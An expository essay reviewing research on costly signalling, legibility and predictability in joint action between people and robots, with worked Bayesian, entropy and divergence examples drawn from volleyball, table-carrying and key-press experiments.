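# Paying to be understood: costly signalling and predictability between cooperating agents

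## What it means to pay for being understood

Agents that work together, whether people, robots or programs, sometimes act less efficiently than they could so that a partner can read them more easily. For example, when two people carry a table, the one walking backwards may not know which room it is going to, while the other does. The direct routes to the study and the dining room may be the same for the first few steps, so a partner who is led along the direct route has to guess at first. An early push to one side shows the partner which room it is. This takes some effort and perhaps a longer path, but it gives the partner time to turn and change grip before they reach the door frame. Researchers in psychology, robotics, economics and biology have studied when this extra effort is worthwhile, and what makes agents keep it up or stop.

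Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, use the table as an example of *signalling*, which they define as intentionally changing one's own behaviour to convey information to another person. Here, the *actor* is the person who signals and the *partner* is the person who reads the behaviour. Speech and pointing can accompany a task without disturbing it much, but the actor uses the same push to shift the table and to inform the partner, so a change made for the partner's sake also changes how the work gets done. The *signalling cost* is what the actor gives up compared with the behaviour that would be best for the task alone. It may be muscular effort, an awkward posture, lost time or a higher risk of missing the target.

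Many movements are informative without being signals in this sense. For example, anyone who watches long enough will see where the table is going. Vesper and Sevdalis (2020), in *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, distinguish information that an observer picks up as a by-product of someone's actions from information that the actor conveys deliberately, as when a dance teacher exaggerates the part of a step that the pupils should copy. In Pezzulo and colleagues' account, a signal can be deliberate without being conscious, and the partner doesn't have to notice that anyone is communicating.

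In the typical signalling experiment, as Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Joint Action*, a *leader* knows something about the task that a *follower* doesn't, and the follower has to rely on the leader's movements to act appropriately. The leader is whoever has this knowledge, regardless of rank, so an employee can lead an employer through a house the employer has never seen. The leader tries to produce *shared understanding*, a match between what the two believe about the goal and about each other's plans. The match can be partial, as when two people carrying a table both know that it is going to the study but only one of them expects it to go in sideways.

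### Why the cost is an investment

The leader makes the effort at once but benefits only later, if the follower reads the push and moves better because of it. A follower who already knows the destination, or who is inattentive, gives the leader no benefit. Pezzulo and colleagues describe earlier research of theirs in which only one of two people knew the joint goal. That person modified her actions, and stopped once her partner's uncertainty had fallen. They do not necessarily regard this as generosity. The leader wants to get the table into the study, and a confused follower makes that harder.

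A small game shows how much being understood can be worth. It comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for building artificial agents that can cooperate with each other and with people. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose a problem to work on, C or D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either as long as they both choose the same one. If both choose C, each gets 1. If Row doesn't know Column's preference and picks D while Column picks C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Row would otherwise guess wrong, Column should be willing to give up as much as half a point to make its preference clear. Row would then gain a whole point without giving up anything, so the agent who gives something up to be understood is not always the one who gains most.

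Dafoe and colleagues say that cooperation requires understanding, communication, the ability to make binding commitments, and institutions. In their sense, an agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. They deliberately include agents that have adapted to these things through evolution or trial-and-error learning without ever reasoning about them. They also point out that understanding depends on how the other party behaves. One strength of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, is that it is clear enough for others to work out what strategy they face.

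The return may take seconds, as with the table, or years. Children put a great deal of early effort into learning words that the people around them will recognise, and Dafoe and colleagues treat this as a large initial investment that makes later communication richer and easier. The economist Michael Spence (1973) opens *Job Market Signaling* with a similar point, made as a joke about his own essay. Readers have more reason to believe he is describing the essay accurately if they expect him to publish repeatedly, because accuracy now would be an investment in his future ability to communicate.

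### Legible and predictable

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish two ways that motion can be easy to read. Motion is *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it, and *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Their everyday example is handwriting. People write legibly in a note for somebody else, forming the letters with some care so that the reader can make them out. In a diary they write from habit and with minimal effort, so the writing may be quite hard to read, but it is still predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect that scrawl.

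Legibility means that an observer can infer the goal from an action, and predictability means that an observer who knows the goal can expect the action. Someone who sees coffee beans going into a grinder infers that coffee is on the way, while someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects to see the beans go in. When only one goal could explain a movement, the expected movement also reveals the goal, which is probably why people tend to assume that a predictable agent must be a clear one. When several goals are possible, a predictable movement may not be legible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm reaching for one of two adjacent targets. The straight reach is efficient and is what an observer would expect, but for most of its length it could be a reach for either target. An early curve away from the wrong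 target is less efficient but more legible.

Dragan and Srinivasa found in user studies that a robot often needed some unpredictability to convey its intent, but that beyond a threshold it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. Roboticists still distinguish legibility from predictability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) scores them separately, gives extra credit for early recognition in the legibility score, and notes that exaggerated motion can raise one score while lowering the other.

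An actor is also more predictable when they perform a movement the same way each time. Vesper and colleagues count steadier timing among the "coordination smoothers" that people use when they can see little of each other. Which kind of behaviour is worth the actor's effort therefore depends on what information the partner lacks. A follower who does not know the room needs legible behaviour, while one who knows the room but has to step through the doorway at the right moment needs predictable behaviour.

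### Two roles of cost

In economics and biology, "costly signalling" usually refers to a theory in which the cost serves a different purpose. In Spence's model of hiring, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before taking them on, and all applicants have reason to say that they are very productive. They also don't look for jobs often enough to build a reputation for honesty. Signalling costs make their signals credible, as reputation otherwise would.

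Spence supposes two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education does not affect productivity in the model, but a level $y$ costs the less productive group $y$ and the more productive group only $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group forgoes education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive group acquires it if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Any threshold between 1 and 2 meets both conditions. At 1.5, a less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 in wages and so does not, while a more productive one spends 0.75 for the same gain. The employer can therefore infer applicants' productivity from their education.

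Education works as a signal here because it costs the more productive applicants less. If it cost everybody the same, everybody would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. If the threshold were below 1, the less productive would get the diploma too. Above that floor, extra cost is wasted. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each of the more productive applicants another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. Everyone can even end up worse off than with no signal. If the groups are of equal size, an employer who can't tell them apart would pay everybody 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive get 1 and the more productive keep 1.25 after paying for their education.

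The biologist Amotz Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, drew a related idea from the peacock's tail. The tail makes the male conspicuous to predators and hampers his escape, and Zahavi suggested that it marks his quality because it handicaps him. A male who survives with such a tail has passed a test that a low-quality male would fail. If the mark imposed no handicap, low-quality males could fake it. Zahavi contrasts such displays with alarm calls, many of which evolved to save energy and reduce the danger from predators. He argues that a courtship display that efficient would not mark quality.

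Spence and Zahavi both describe an *honesty-preserving cost*, one that keeps a signal truthful because a dishonest sender would not find it worth bearing. The leader carrying the table doesn't need one, because pushing left when the table is going right would only bring it up against the wall. The push would be just as believable if it took no effort, and simply saying "the study" would be better still if the leader can do so. For partners with a common goal, the cost is mainly a burden, and they should keep it as low as they can. Spence (2001) remarks in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* that signals are not terribly complicated when the parties have the same incentives. The two roles of cost differ in what would happen if it fell to zero. The carriers would be better off, but the employer could no longer learn anything from applicants' diplomas.

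The same difference appears in *cheap talk*, the game theorist's term for messages that are free to send and bind no one. Dafoe and colleagues note that cheap talk generally works better the more the parties' preferences agree. Two hunters who both do best by hunting a stag together can coordinate if one of them says "stag", because a hunter who is believed then does best by going after the stag. But two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, may talk and still collide, because each has a reason to ignore what the other says.

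Most real cases mix the two. Dafoe and colleagues put pure common interest and pure conflict at the ends of a range, with most situations in between. The carriers agree about the study, but each might prefer the other to take more of the weight, and a push that shows the direction can also shift the load. A volleyball player who exaggerates a pass to help her teammates also shows it to the other team, and in the next rally she may exaggerate a pass she does not intend to make. Extra effort to be clear may also be evidence of good faith, since a partner who saw no future in the work would be less likely to make it. Biologists disagree about whether cost keeps signals honest. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) attributes honesty to trade-offs instead, and separate models address whether costly signals last in evolving populations.

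### Measuring what the partner knows

To say how much a signal helps, researchers need a model of how the follower draws conclusions. Most use Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The follower starts with a probability for each possible goal. On seeing the leader do something, the follower asks how likely that action would be under each goal, and shifts belief towards the goals that make it likely:

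$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

Dragan and Srinivasa base the likelihoods on a finding in psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. If a path would be an inefficient way to reach the right-hand object, that is evidence that the hand is not going there.

Suppose the room has a left door and a right door, and the follower thinks them equally likely. Out of ten times, a leader heading for the left door out of habit starts to the left three times, straight ahead six times, and to the right once, to get round a chair. For a leader heading for the right door, the left and right figures are swapped. The follower learns nothing from a start straight ahead, because it is equally likely for either door. A start to the left is three times as likely if the table is going left, so it raises the follower's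 belief in the left door from 50% to 75%. A second push to the left, if it is independent evidence of the same strength, raises it to 90%.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the follower still is. It is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$. The follower begins with 1 bit, has 0.81 after the first push and 0.47 after the second. With four equally likely doors, the follower would have begun with 2 bits. Entropy does not measure whether the follower is right. A successful feint also lowers it but leaves the victim confidently wrong, so low entropy does not guarantee shared understanding.

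The other quantity concerns the leader. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the leader's behaviour when signalling from the same leader's habit. For a signalling distribution $P$ and a habitual one $Q$, it is $\sum P \log_2 (P/Q)$, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as the leader more often does what is rare under the habit. If the leader bound for the left door starts left five times in ten and straight ahead four times, the divergence is 0.13 bits. If the leader starts left eight times in ten and straight ahead only once, it is 0.87 bits. The follower then gets the informative push much more often, but the leader has moved much further from the usual way of walking. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and measured from the habit to the stronger signal it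 is 1.13 bits.

Pezzulo and colleagues use this divergence as the cost term in their formal model of signalling by movement. It is only a stand-in for the effort and strain of moving, since a very unusual movement can take hardly any effort and a slightly unusual one can hurt the actor's back. They acknowledge that the model leaves out muscles and biomechanics and assumes, for simplicity, that the cost is proportional to the deviation from the original path.

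## Choosing an action that sets the true goal apart

A signalling actor has to weigh how far to depart from habit against how likely the partner is to recognise the action. Pezzulo and colleagues' main example is a volleyball player about to pass left or right. Her teammate knows roughly what her usual pass in each direction looks like, but the two look much the same at first, and he would like to start running before the ball leaves her hands. She has to decide how to alter her pass, and by how much, so that he recognises it sooner and the ball still arrives.

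### From the partner's inference to the actor's movement

In the model, each action is an average path with a range of likely positions around it at every moment. The range describes how the position of the player's arm varies from one left pass to the next. The teammate makes the same Bayesian calculation as the follower with the two doors, repeats it as the arm moves, and settles on the most probable action. This works only if the ranges he has in mind are roughly the same as hers, which implies, as Pezzulo and colleagues note, that the two can perform similar actions. A complete beginner might infer less from watching her.

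To make a wrong answer less likely, the player amplifies the differences between the pass she is making and the one she isn't, which Pezzulo and colleagues call *dissimilation*. Signers do something similar when they shape two successive signs so that a viewer can tell them apart more easily.

To produce the altered pass, the model filters the ordinary one. It draws a position at random from the range for a left pass and then keeps it or throws it away, with a higher chance of throwing it away if the position would also be typical of a right pass. A weight on each alternative sets how strict the filter is. A simple filter of this kind would keep a position $x$ with probability

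$$1 - w\,\frac{p(x \mid m_{\text{other}})}{\max_{x'} p(x' \mid m_{\text{other}})}$$

where $p(x \mid m_{\text{other}})$ measures how typical the position is of the other action, and $w$ runs from 0, which keeps everything, to 1, which always rejects the single most typical position of the other action.

Suppose that halfway through the movement, a left pass puts the arm at +1 on average and a right pass puts it at -1, each with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of left passes fall between 0 and 2. With $w$ at 1, this filter discards 26% of left passes, mostly ones near the middle, and the rest average 1.35. With $w$ at 0.5, it discards 13% and the rest average 1.15. The player might have made any of the remaining passes anyway, so they will probably still deliver the ball, but they also can't be very far from her habits.

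### How much exaggeration is worth it

Pezzulo and colleagues have the actor choose the weights by minimising an objective with three parts. The first is the cost, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the normal movement, which covers both physical effort and the mental work of planning something unfamiliar. The second is the amount of signalling, which is zero for an ordinary movement and which the actor can adjust while moving. The third is the actor's estimate of how probable the correct action will look to the partner, together with the confidence threshold at which the partner decides. The objective also includes a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. In *Using sensorimotor communication to enhance on-line social interactions*, Pezzulo and Vesper (2016) call the amount of signalling λ (lambda) and describe it as the result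 of weighing the leader's cost against how much more the follower, or the pair, gains from recognition with signalling than without it.

The volleyball numbers show why the best amount is usually moderate. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the player shift the whole range for her left pass outwards instead of filtering it, and leave its spread alone. If the teammate starts out thinking that the two passes are equally likely and sees her arm at $x$, he gives a left pass a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. Moving the average from 1 to $\mu$ costs her $(\mu-1)^2/2$ nats of divergence. (A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but larger, at about 1.44 bits.)

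| Average position of the arm | Belief in a left pass on seeing that position | Share of left passes that one glimpse puts on the correct side | Divergence from habit, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (her habit) | 0.88 | 84% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 2 |

The glimpse column allows for her arm rarely being exactly at its average position. It shows much the same pattern as the belief column. Going from 1 to 2 raises the teammate's belief by ten percentage points and takes half a nat, while going from 2 to 3 raises it by less than two points and takes another nat and a half.

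How far she should go depends on how much she values being understood. Suppose his complete certainty is worth $V$ nats to her, and she chooses the shift that maximises $V$ times his belief, minus the divergence. She then goes to 1.5 if $V$ is about 5.5, to 2 if it is about 28, and to 3 only if it is about 400. A little exaggeration is worthwhile for any positive $V$, because the first small shift adds almost no divergence while his belief starts to rise immediately.

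How much she gains by shifting also depends on what he already expects. If he already thinks a left pass is nine times as likely as a right one, an ordinary pass at position 1 raises the probability he assigns to a left pass to 0.985, and shifting to position 2 adds only about one percentage point.

The cost is the weakest part of this calculation. It grows with the square of the shift only because the ranges are bell curves, and real costs may be quite different. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that footballers who try to disguise a penalty kick sometimes miss the goal. The risk of a miss could be negligible over a wide range of movements and then increase sharply. It probably also changes during the movement, because an odd path early on leaves time for correction, while one at the end can lead to a dropped ball or a missed grasp.

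It is also unclear whether anyone does this calculation, even unconsciously. The actor would have to simulate the partner's inference for every amount of exaggeration considered. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that this is demanding and that they don't know how the brain would manage it. They suggest that people may simulate an observer by reusing the models they use to control their own movements.

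### Leaders and followers reaching for a bottle

Pezzulo and colleagues first generated artificial, noisy paths for reaches to the left and to the right, which overlapped heavily so that they would be hard to tell apart. A program learned the range of paths for each reach from 100 examples, and an artificial Bayesian observer then tried to recognise new movements, some ordinary and some with signalling. After a short initial stretch in which nothing could reduce the ambiguity, the signalling paths moved away from the ordinary ones, then back towards them at the end. The observer recognised the signalling movements faster and more accurately. This is mostly a check that the mathematics works, since the artificial observer reads movements with the same assumptions that the artificial actor uses to produce them.

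They took their human movement data from *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions* (Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues, 2013). In that study, seven pairs of people sat opposite each other at a table. Each person had a bottle-shaped object 30 centimetres tall, with a narrow upper part that calls for a precision grip and a wide lower part that calls for the whole hand. Each pair had to grasp their bottles at the same moment, and their pay depended on how often they succeeded.

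On each trial, one of them heard a high or low tone that specified which part of the bottle to grasp. The other heard only the word "same" or "opposite", so had to work out where to reach by watching the first person's hand. They weren't allowed to talk. Sacheli and colleagues never told them there were leaders and followers, and each person took both roles in turn.

When leading, people raised the wrist higher to reach the top of the bottle, and kept it lower to reach the bottom, than when following. They also opened the hand less for the precision grip. Their grip varied less from trial to trial, which helps a partner in a different way from exaggeration. They reached top speed earlier in the movement, and Sacheli and colleagues think this may have given the partner more time to see where the hand was going, because it left a longer phase of slowing down.

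A difference between leaders and followers doesn't by itself show that the leaders exaggerated. A follower who isn't sure where to go may take a middle path, and any leader would look extreme by comparison. Followers in this experiment were influenced by the movements they saw. When they had to grasp the bottom of the bottle while the leader reached for the top, they lifted the wrist higher than when both grasped the bottom. Leaders reaching for the bottom took their low path whichever part the partner was grasping.

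Pezzulo and colleagues had a better comparison because they used baseline movements in which nobody needed to signal. Their program learned the ordinary ranges for reaching up and reaching down from these movements. They then calculated the paths expected from leaders with different amounts of signalling (λ) and compared these with the leaders' actual paths. The error was larger when they assumed no signalling, and it fell close to zero for various values of λ. The fit was best when they let λ change during the movement.

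This could mean that leaders signal until the follower starts to move with confidence and then stop. It could equally mean that exaggeration gets riskier as the hand nears the bottle. The model doesn't explain how people choose λ, which Pezzulo and colleagues list among its limitations, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Because λ can take a new value at every moment, the model can also fit a wide range of behaviour. I therefore put more weight on the finding that some signalling fits better than none than on the exact rise and fall of λ.

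### More than two goals

With only two possible goals, the actor can signal one by moving away from the other. Pezzulo and colleagues also ran their artificial test with three reaches, to the left, the centre and the right. The best signal for the left reach was a larger and longer deviation when it had to be distinguished from the central reach than when it had to be distinguished from the right reach, which was further away.

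The same is true of the volleyball example. Suppose the teammate has ruled out a right pass and is wondering whether the ball will go left or straight ahead, and that a straight pass would put the arm at 0 on average. If he sees the arm at position 1, he now gives a left pass a probability of only 0.62, and if he sees it at 2, he gives it 0.82. To raise that probability to 0.88, the level an ordinary left pass reached when the alternative was a right pass, the player has to shift to 2.5, at a cost of more than a nat.

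An actor who misjudges what the partner is considering can therefore signal in the correct direction and still stop too early. Worse, an exaggeration that worked well against the pass to the right can create a new ambiguity. If there is a third teammate further out to the left, and a pass to that teammate would put the arm at 3, then for a partner who takes the movement at face value, an arm at 2 is exactly as likely to mean the far pass as the near one.

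The model requires the actor to know the alternatives, but often the actor doesn't, or there are too many to consider. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that actors may then vary their movements less, or emphasise whatever is distinctive about the action without contrasting it with any particular alternative, for example by saying "hoooouse" to make the word easier to recognise. They predict that when the alternatives are known, actors will adjust their signals to the alternatives they believe the partner has in mind. They had not tested this, but they mention ongoing experiments by Cordula Vesper in which leaders made larger movements when the possible targets were further apart, and the size of the movement carried information about the target's location.

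### Robots that plan for an observer

A robot has no habits from which to calculate a divergence, so roboticists start from efficiency. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, give each path $\xi$ a cost $C[\xi]$, which might reflect its length or how abruptly the robot moves. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. For an observer who has seen the robot go from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the probability of a goal $G$ is

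$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$. The fraction compares the path so far, plus the best way of finishing it, with the best path from the start. A goal becomes less probable the more of a detour the robot would have made if it were going there.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, which lasts for a time $T$:

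$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so early clarity counts for more. A path that leaves the observer 50% confident in the true goal until halfway through and then removes all doubt scores 0.63. If it removes all doubt after a quarter of the time, it scores 0.78.

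Suppose a robot hand has to reach one of two cups ten units ahead, one a unit right of centre and the other a unit left, and that shorter paths count as more efficient. If the hand goes straight to the right-hand cup, an observer who initially thought both cups equally likely gives the correct one a probability of only 55% when the hand is halfway there. If the hand instead passes two units right of centre at the halfway point and then turns in towards the cup, the probability at that point is 68% and the whole path is about 4% longer. Swinging five units out raises the probability to 80% but makes the path a third longer than the direct one. The exact percentages depend on how strongly the observer expects efficiency, but here too the benefit levels off as the path gets longer.

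However, the formula never lowers the right-hand cup's probability just because the hand swings wide. The extra length makes the path an unlikely way to reach either cup, and most of that effect cancels out when the observer divides the probability between the two. A person watching the hand swing far to the right might instead conclude that it was reaching for something else or had broken down.

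In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) address this by capping the cost. The robot looks for the most legible path among those with $C[\xi] \le \beta$, which they call a trust region because it is where they trust the model of the observer. In their user studies, legibility increased significantly within this region, and the confusion already mentioned appeared outside it.

The volleyball model leaves this out. Pezzulo and colleagues account for the effort that deviation takes from the actor, but in their formula the partner's inference keeps improving as the movement gets more extreme. With real observers, too much exaggeration can obscure the message. Even a robot that could make a detour with practically no effort would therefore have a reason to limit its exaggeration.

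Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2018), in *Sensorimotor Communication for Humans and Robots*, bring the two approaches closer by applying the human model to robots, using simulations in which the robot balances its own effort against the success of the interaction. Under either approach, somebody has to specify what counts as an efficient movement, and a robot arm may be able to bend in ways that a human arm can't. The psychologist Vesper (2016) argues that the standard should be human efficiency. The path that takes the least effort for the robot's joints can look needlessly elaborate to a person, who might then mistake it for a signal.

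### Whether people read exaggeration as intended

The robot studies are the most direct evidence because they compare how well people can infer a robot's goal from different paths to it. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed their formulas' prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. But like the trust-region studies, these experiments involved observers who were trying to work out the robot's goal. A partner busy with their own task may have less attention to spare.

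In the bottle experiment, both people followed their instructions without a false start on about 94% of trials. A follower who guessed which part of the bottle to grasp would have been wrong half the time, so followers must have got the information from the leaders' movements. Followers also took longer than leaders to start moving, so some of their success may have come from waiting. Sacheli and colleagues had no group of leaders who were forbidden to exaggerate, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the exaggeration helped.

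It also suggests how exaggeration could backfire. On trials where the follower had to do the opposite of the leader, the follower's tendency to copy was correlated with worse timing. The correlation was modest, at -0.29, and appeared in reaches to the lower part of the bottle. When Sacheli and colleagues compared each pair's best-timed quarter of trials with its worst-timed quarter, the copying appeared only in the worst. If people find it harder to avoid copying a more conspicuous movement, a leader who lifts the wrist to signal "top" could make it more difficult for the follower to go low. When the follower is supposed to do the same as the leader, the tendency to copy would be harmless or even useful.

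It is less clear whether partners notice that they are being signalled to. In *The body talks*, a review of research on communication through movement, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues say that future experiments need to test whether actors intend to communicate and whether their partners recognise that intention. They propose flexibility as a mark of intentional signalling. Actors should exaggerate their movements when acting with a partner who is uncertain, but not when acting alone.

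In principle, a partner could detect a signal by checking whether a movement fits the actor's signalling range better than their ordinary range. This would resolve the case of the teammate further out to the left. If the player's arm is at position 2, a partner who assumes the player isn't exaggerating can't choose between the near pass and the far one, but one who knows that the player exaggerates can allow for it.

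## Being steady so that a partner can anticipate

A partner can allow for an actor's habits only if those habits are regular. The volleyball player's teammate compares her arm with her earlier passes, and the less those passes varied, the more he can tell from one glimpse. An actor can therefore also inform a partner by being steady, that is, by doing the same thing in the same way each time so that the partner can predict it accurately from past behaviour. Unlike exaggeration, this can work even when the partner can't see the movement.

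### Pressing a key together

Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011), in *Making oneself predictable*, tested whether people coordinate by keeping their timing steady. Pairs did a reaction task in which each person chose between two responses and pressed a key. In two experiments they tried to press at the same moment, and in a third they tried to press in close succession. They had no rhythm to follow and no continuous information about what their partner was doing. In all three experiments, people's timing varied less when they worked together than when they did the task alone, and the less it varied, the better they coordinated.

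Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, later explained how people had probably become steadier. People had also responded faster with a partner than alone, and fast responses tend to vary less than slow ones. Steadiness still predicted how closely the presses coincided after accounting for average speed, so hurrying seems to have helped mainly by making people steadier. Hurrying presumably took some effort and left them less time to choose the correct key.

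Suppose two people aim for the same moment and their timing errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds each. The gap between their presses then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{30^2 + 30^2} \approx 42 \text{ ms}$$

If both cut their errors to 20 ms, the figure falls to about 28 ms. If only one of them does, it falls to 36 ms, so one person's effort improves the result for both. Steadiness also helps when someone is off target, because a partner can adjust more easily to a person who is always 50 ms late than to one who is late half the time.

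### When the partner is hidden

In the key-press experiments, people couldn't usefully exaggerate their movements. In *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) gave 16 pairs a task in which they could either exaggerate or be steady. The two people sat at adjacent screens, and each moved a cursor from the outer edge to a target in the middle, sometimes around an obstacle. They had to be fast and arrive together. Both always knew where the target was. In one condition a partition hid the partner's screen and hand, though each person still heard a tone when the other arrived. Everyone also did the task alone, before and after.

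| Condition | Average time to target | Standard deviation of that time | Area between path and straight line | Average gap between arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 705 ms | 152 ms | 115 cm² | |
| Together, partner hidden | 603 ms | 108 ms | 115 cm² | 119 ms |
| Together, partner visible | 659 ms | 125 ms | 125 cm² | 109 ms |
| Alone, after | 576 ms | 111 ms | 120 cm² | |

With the partner hidden, people were faster and steadier than in their first solo block, and their paths stayed about the same. With the partner visible, they steadied their timing less and took more curved paths. The average gap did not differ statistically significantly between the two conditions. When the partner was hidden, steadier timing was associated with smaller gaps. When the partner was visible, smaller gaps were associated with more curved paths and with less variation in the curve from one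 movement to the next.

If two people's arrival times are independent and follow the same bell curve, the average gap between them should be about 1.13 times their standard deviation. That gives 122 ms for the hidden pairs, close to the 119 ms they achieved. For the visible pairs it gives 141 ms, but they achieved 109 ms, presumably because they were adjusting to each other. The comparison is rough because partners always faced the same obstacles, which would bring their times together, and some people were faster than others, which would push them apart.

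The hidden pairs may simply have become steadier with practice. By the end of the session people were just as steady alone. Vesper and colleagues think practice is unlikely to be the full explanation, because steadiness predicted coordination among the hidden pairs, and in the 2011 study it had done so only when people intended to coordinate. This is weak evidence, since two people who vary less will tend to arrive closer together whether they became steadier on purpose or through practice. The comparison between hidden and visible partners is more persuasive. Half the pairs did the hidden condition first and half did it second, so practice can't easily explain why people were steadier when they couldn't see each other.

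An earlier version of the task, with 12 pairs, showed more directly that hidden partners relied less on each other's current movements. Vesper and colleagues shuffled one partner's recorded arrival times, so that each was paired with the other partner's arrival on a different trial. The gaps between arrivals grew in both conditions, but they grew more for partners who had been able to see each other. Hidden partners had generally aimed to arrive at the usual time, so one ordinary trial was a fairly good substitute for another. Hurrying led to few mistakes. The researchers discarded 1.1% of trials with a hidden partner because someone was too slow or touched the obstacle, compared with 0.7% with a visible one.

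### Helping a partner or hindering one

People may also become faster and steadier because somebody else is there, or fall into a partner's rhythm without meaning to. Glover and Dixon, in *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action*, try to exclude both possibilities with a game that stays the same while the players' aims change. After a tone, the first player presses a key whenever they like, and the second player has to press another key as soon as possible afterwards. The first player tries to make this easy when cooperating, and when competing tries to make it hard without speaking or moving anything except the finger on the key.

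In the 32 pairs that Glover and Dixon analysed, cooperating first players pressed after an average of 1.1 seconds (standard deviation 0.3), and competing first players after 3.0 seconds (standard deviation 2.6). Second players responded in 199 ms when the first player was helping and 232 ms when the first player was hindering.

To see whether predictability explained this difference, Glover and Dixon estimated the chance that the first player would press in any given millisecond if they hadn't already. A second player who knows that the press is imminent can get ready for it. The chance was typically about 1 in 240 in the cooperative game and about 1 in 1,700 in the competitive game. Once they took this into account, whether the players were cooperating or competing explained nothing more about the second player's speed. A second experiment replaced the first player with a schematic hand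 on a screen and found a similar effect, so the second players weren't just picking up subtle bodily cues.

This is good evidence that people control how predictable they are and that it matters to a partner. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from cooperators making themselves steadier, because there was no neutral condition and the competitors were deliberately spreading out their presses. It also shows that people don't have to hurry to be steady. A cooperating first player could have pressed the moment the tone sounded, but typically waited about a second, so being predictable meant a short delay. Glover and Dixon suggest that the first players may have wanted to be sure their partner was ready, or may have found a relaxed rhythm less tiring than staying constantly alert.

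People can also be steady in one respect but not in another. In *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions*, people produced definitions either alone or with a partner, and those with a partner varied less in how long they waited before starting a turn. But when 55 other people tried to guess the last word of each definition, they found the joint ones less predictable. The joint task was probably harder, so conversation itself may not make people's words less predictable, but the result shows that regular timing doesn't guarantee predictable content.

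### Why the expected path may not be the clearest

The robot hand reaching for one of two cups shows why an actor may not be able to be as legible and as predictable as possible at the same time. If an observer doesn't know which cup the hand is reaching for, swinging out to the right makes it easier to recognise the right-hand cup as the target.

A second observer might already know that the hand is going to the right-hand cup. Under the same assumptions as before, each extra unit of length makes a path less likely by a factor of about 2.7. A swing of two units is about two-thirds as likely as the direct reach, and a swing of five units only about 3% as likely. The detour helped the first observer find the goal, but this observer already knows it, so the detour only makes the hand harder to anticipate.

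The first observer needs evidence against the other cup, while the second already has a forecast and is helped most when it comes true. A direct reach could help both observers in these ways only if the cups were much further apart.

A partner's knowledge can also change during a single movement. An actor might swing wide at first, while the partner is still guessing. The actor might then finish in the usual way so that the partner can time their own arrival. The legibility score favours this pattern because it gives most weight to early clarity.

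The cursor experiment complicates the rule that exaggeration is for partners who don't know the goal. Both people knew the target, but they still took more curved paths when they could see each other. Vesper and colleagues interpret the curves as information about when each person would arrive. So it also matters whether the partner can watch. A regular arrival time helps even a partner behind a partition, who can't see any exaggeration. The visible pairs who did best were consistent in how they curved, so an actor can exaggerate and still be steady. This takes some control, because the pairs who curved their paths more also tended to vary the curve more.

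### A partner who varies in a regular way

A person's movements can vary a lot and still be predictable, as when a dancer uses many different steps but does them in the same order every night. In *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?*, Sabu, Curioni and colleagues (2020) separated variability from unpredictability by connecting pairs of people with an elastic band.

One member of each pair was an ordinary participant and the other worked for the experimenters. They sat on opposite sides of a screen, each holding a handle, and moved through a sequence of eight targets at one target per second. The participant had to hit the centre of each target and land at the same moment as the partner. Whenever the partner moved, the band pulled on the participant's hand. The strength of the pull varied a great deal within a sequence for some participants and stayed much the same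 for others, but the average distance between the two hands was similar for both groups.

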